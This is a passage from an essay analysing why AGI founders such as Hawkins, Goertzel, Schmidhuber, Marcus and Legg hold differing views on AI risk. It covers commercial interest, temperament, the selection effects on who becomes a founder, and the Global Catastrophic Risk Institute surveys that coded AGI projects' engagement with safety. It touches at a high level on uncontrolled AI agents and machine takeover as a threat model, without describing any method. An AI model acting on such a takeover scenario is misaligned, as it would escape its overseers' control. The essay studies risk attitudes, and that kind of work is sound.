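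Goertzel and Schmidhuber both expect AIs to become independent minds that people cannot fully control, yet they are less worried than this view would suggest. Goertzel is reassured by his hope that such minds would tend towards compassion, and Schmidhuber by his belief that they would have better things to do than harm people. Whether they see AI as a tool or an agent is therefore a poor predictor of their level of concern. One would also need to know how they expect an uncontrolled agent to behave and whether they would mind machines taking over.

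### Commercial interest and temperament

Commercial interest could easily have influenced what founders said, but it probably didn't create most of their views. Marcus, Schmidhuber and Goertzel had all taken positions on the danger before they started Geometric Intelligence, NNAISENSE and SingularityNET. Their companies therefore weren't the original cause of those positions, but self-interest may still have been, because a founder's career and reputation can depend on his approach years before he starts a company.

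Legg had at least as much commercial interest as any of them. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues. He could have gained by calling his technology harmless, but he signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Warnings can also help sell a product. But if commercial interest can explain both reassurance and alarm, it does not predict which a founder will choose.

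By 2011, Legg had helped to found a company that would later compete in an AI arms race, and his answers that year show that he was also concerned about the risk. He thought the world should spend much more on reducing it, but that money alone was unlikely to help much and could even make things worse. He considered the main obstacle cultural, because few researchers took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes. He also feared that once they did, companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

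Temperament is harder to test as an explanation, because nobody measured it separately from the founders' opinions. If we call Hawkins calm only because he is unworried about AI, his calmness cannot explain why he is unworried. His views on other dangers are better evidence of his temperament, and self-replication frightens him. Goertzel and Rosa also worried about some dangers.

A narrower trait, confidence in one's own judgement, fits the founders better. All of them backed an approach that most of their field had rejected or ignored, or promised to go beyond the usual methods. Someone willing to do that may also be willing to dismiss a warning that others take seriously. But confidence may explain why people hold firmly to a position without explaining which position they hold. Yudkowsky was equally confident in his own unpopular view, that AGI would kill everyone.

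### What the surveys of AGI projects found

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's surveys cover many more projects than the founders' own. Baum identified 45 AGI projects in 2017. For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched company databases and code repositories as well as research papers and websites, and found 72. They gave each project one of four codes for its engagement with safety:

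- active, if it had dedicated efforts on AGI safety;
- moderate, if it acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts;
- dismissive, if it argued that the concerns were wrong or misguided;
- unspecified, if they could not find enough information.

They coded 18 projects as active, 12 as moderate and only 4 as dismissive, and could not identify a position for the other 38. When they applied their new search and coding methods to projects operating in 2017, they coded 16 as active, 11 as moderate and 4 as dismissive, with 39 unspecified. The proportion coded active or moderate therefore rose only from 39 to 42 per cent.

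Their codes for the founders' projects need to be read together with the evidence behind them.

| Project | Code in 2020 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numenta's brain-based software | Dismissive | A 2015 statement by Hawkins that he saw no threat to humanity |
| OpenCog | Active | A belief that AGI should behave more ethically than any human |
| SingularityNET | Unspecified | None identified |
| Vicarious | Active | Website commitments on industrial safety and product safety |
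| GoodAI | Active | A dedicated safety team and work on the AI race |
| NNAISENSE | Moderate | A researcher's 2016 proposal to study the safety of AI that learns from experience |
| Uber AI Labs, formerly Geometric Intelligence | Unspecified | None identified |

Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, but the two received different codes. The evidence for OpenCog's code is largely an optimistic prediction about AGI, which could equally support the view that its developers saw less need for safety work. NNAISENSE received its code because of one of its researchers, Bas Steunebrink, not because of anything Schmidhuber had written. Uber's laboratory was no longer Marcus's project by 2020, so its code is not evidence about him.

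A project could also count as active on safety while rejecting the main risk argument. Susaro, a small company led by Richard Loosemore, promised an unprecedented degree of safety in its systems, but Loosemore called a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios logically incoherent. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded Susaro as active because they gave priority to evidence of safety work. That is reasonable for a survey of what projects do, but it can mislead anyone who uses the survey to measure how worried the projects were.

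The survey provides a rough test of whether commercial pressure makes developers ignore safety. Of the projects based only at companies, 19 out of 42 (45 per cent) were coded as active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 out of 13 (38 per cent) based only at universities. This is the opposite of what one would expect if commercial pressure had that effect. But if one more of the 13 university projects had been coded as active or moderate, their share would have been 46 per cent. Companies also have more reason to advertise their concern for safety.

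Public statements are an even poorer guide to commercial motives. Only 3 of the 45 projects based at least partly at companies listed profit as a goal, and GoodAI and Vicarious explicitly rejected it. Baum had already warned in 2017 that many companies presumably sought profit without saying so.

Neither survey coded projects by technical approach, so neither can show directly whether the approach affects attitudes to safety, but their descriptions of brain-based projects offer some evidence. Numenta was dismissive of safety concerns, but Vicarious was active on safety. So were the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, and Leabra, an academic project that models neural activity and had published ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. Several other brain-based projects had no identifiable position. An interest in copying the brain therefore did not commit people to Hawkins's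 view.

The survey has other weaknesses as a test of founders' beliefs. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mostly in English, used only public information and acknowledged that other researchers might have classified the same material differently. Goertzel and Rosa commented on drafts, which may have corrected errors about their projects but also gave them a chance to influence the survey. Numenta was classified based on a five-year-old statement.

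### Who becomes a founder

People who think AGI will probably kill everyone rarely start companies to build it. Founders are therefore an unusual sample, and comparing them with one another can hide a real effect of their approach on their views about risk. Suppose that 1,000 researchers favour copying the brain and 1,000 favour another route. If 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second are unworried about AGI, the approach makes a difference of 20 percentage points. If 2 per cent of unworried researchers but only 0.5 per cent of worried ones start a company, about 86 per cent of founders from the first group and 73 per cent from the second will be unworried, a difference of 13 points.

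| | Unworried founders | Worried founders | Share unworried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the brain | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Another route | 8 | 3 | 73% |

The two groups of founders differ by only 13 points, which could easily be due to chance with so few founders. Most founders in both groups are unworried, so an observer might conclude that their approach to building AGI hardly affects their views of its dangers.

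The same problem affects the critics. Byrnes and Yudkowsky work on AI safety because they think the danger is serious, so comparing founders with safety researchers exaggerates how divided people in general are. An ideal study would follow a large group of students from before they chose an approach and record their views on AGI and its dangers every few years. But the founders' statements come from different decades, usually in reply to different questions, and nobody recorded what most of them thought at the beginning.

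### A cause or a vocabulary

Someone's approach to building AGI can cause their view of its dangers, or it can give them terms for defending a view they would have held anyway. One way to tell which is to check whether the view changes when the theory or the machine does, as it should if the approach is the cause.

Hawkins's view of AI's dangers hardly changed between his books of 2004 and 2021, although Numenta published the thousand-brains theory in the years between. He could fairly reply that his argument had depended from the start on separating the neocortex from the old brain. But he was also unworried about language models, which have no such separation, so that part of his confidence must have come from something other than this argument.

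Schmidhuber's arguments changed more than his level of concern did. Only one of his reasons for expecting AIs to spare people, that AIs would be interested in life, comes directly from his work on curiosity. Marcus was more concerned, and he also kept his view while his main reason changed from machines that outwit people to unreliable machines that people misuse.

Someone can have several arguments for a conclusion without having chosen the conclusion first, just as an engineer can rightly give three independent reasons why a bridge is safe. But when one argument fails and the person's confidence stays the same, it is reasonable to suspect that their confidence didn't depend much on that argument.

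People can cite the brain in support of opposing views about what would make AGI safe. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative argues that it is relatively safe to build the first AGI in a form similar to humans, whereas Hawkins expects his machines to be safe because he would leave out much of what makes humans dangerous. A theory of how the brain works could settle their disagreement only if it also explained which parts of human motivation keep people from harming one another.

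The founders' approaches had a much clearer effect on which step of the risk argument they disputed than on how worried they were. Hawkins studied a part of the brain that he thought had no motives, and he disputed the claim about goals. Goertzel designed a system in which many processes interact, and he doubted that a real mind would keep one goal for ever. Rosa planned to teach skills gradually and hoped that familiar habits would make harmful strategies less likely. Their years of technical work probably influenced which objections came to mind.

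A technical approach can also reasonably affect one's view of the risk. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes a research project based on the premise that benefits and risks "materialise very differently" under different approaches. The project set out to compare approaches including brain-inspired AI, cognitive architectures and learning through a curriculum. The premise was not a result of the research, but it is sensible, because a machine that only answers questions would probably fail in different ways from a robot that pursues a goal for years.

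A founder's knowledge of his own design can reassure people only about that design. Even if Hawkins is right about all cortical machines, he could be wrong about the danger from AI, because someone else could build AGI differently. Rosa's work on the AI race and Marcus's proposals for regulation avoid this problem because they do not depend on whose approach succeeds.
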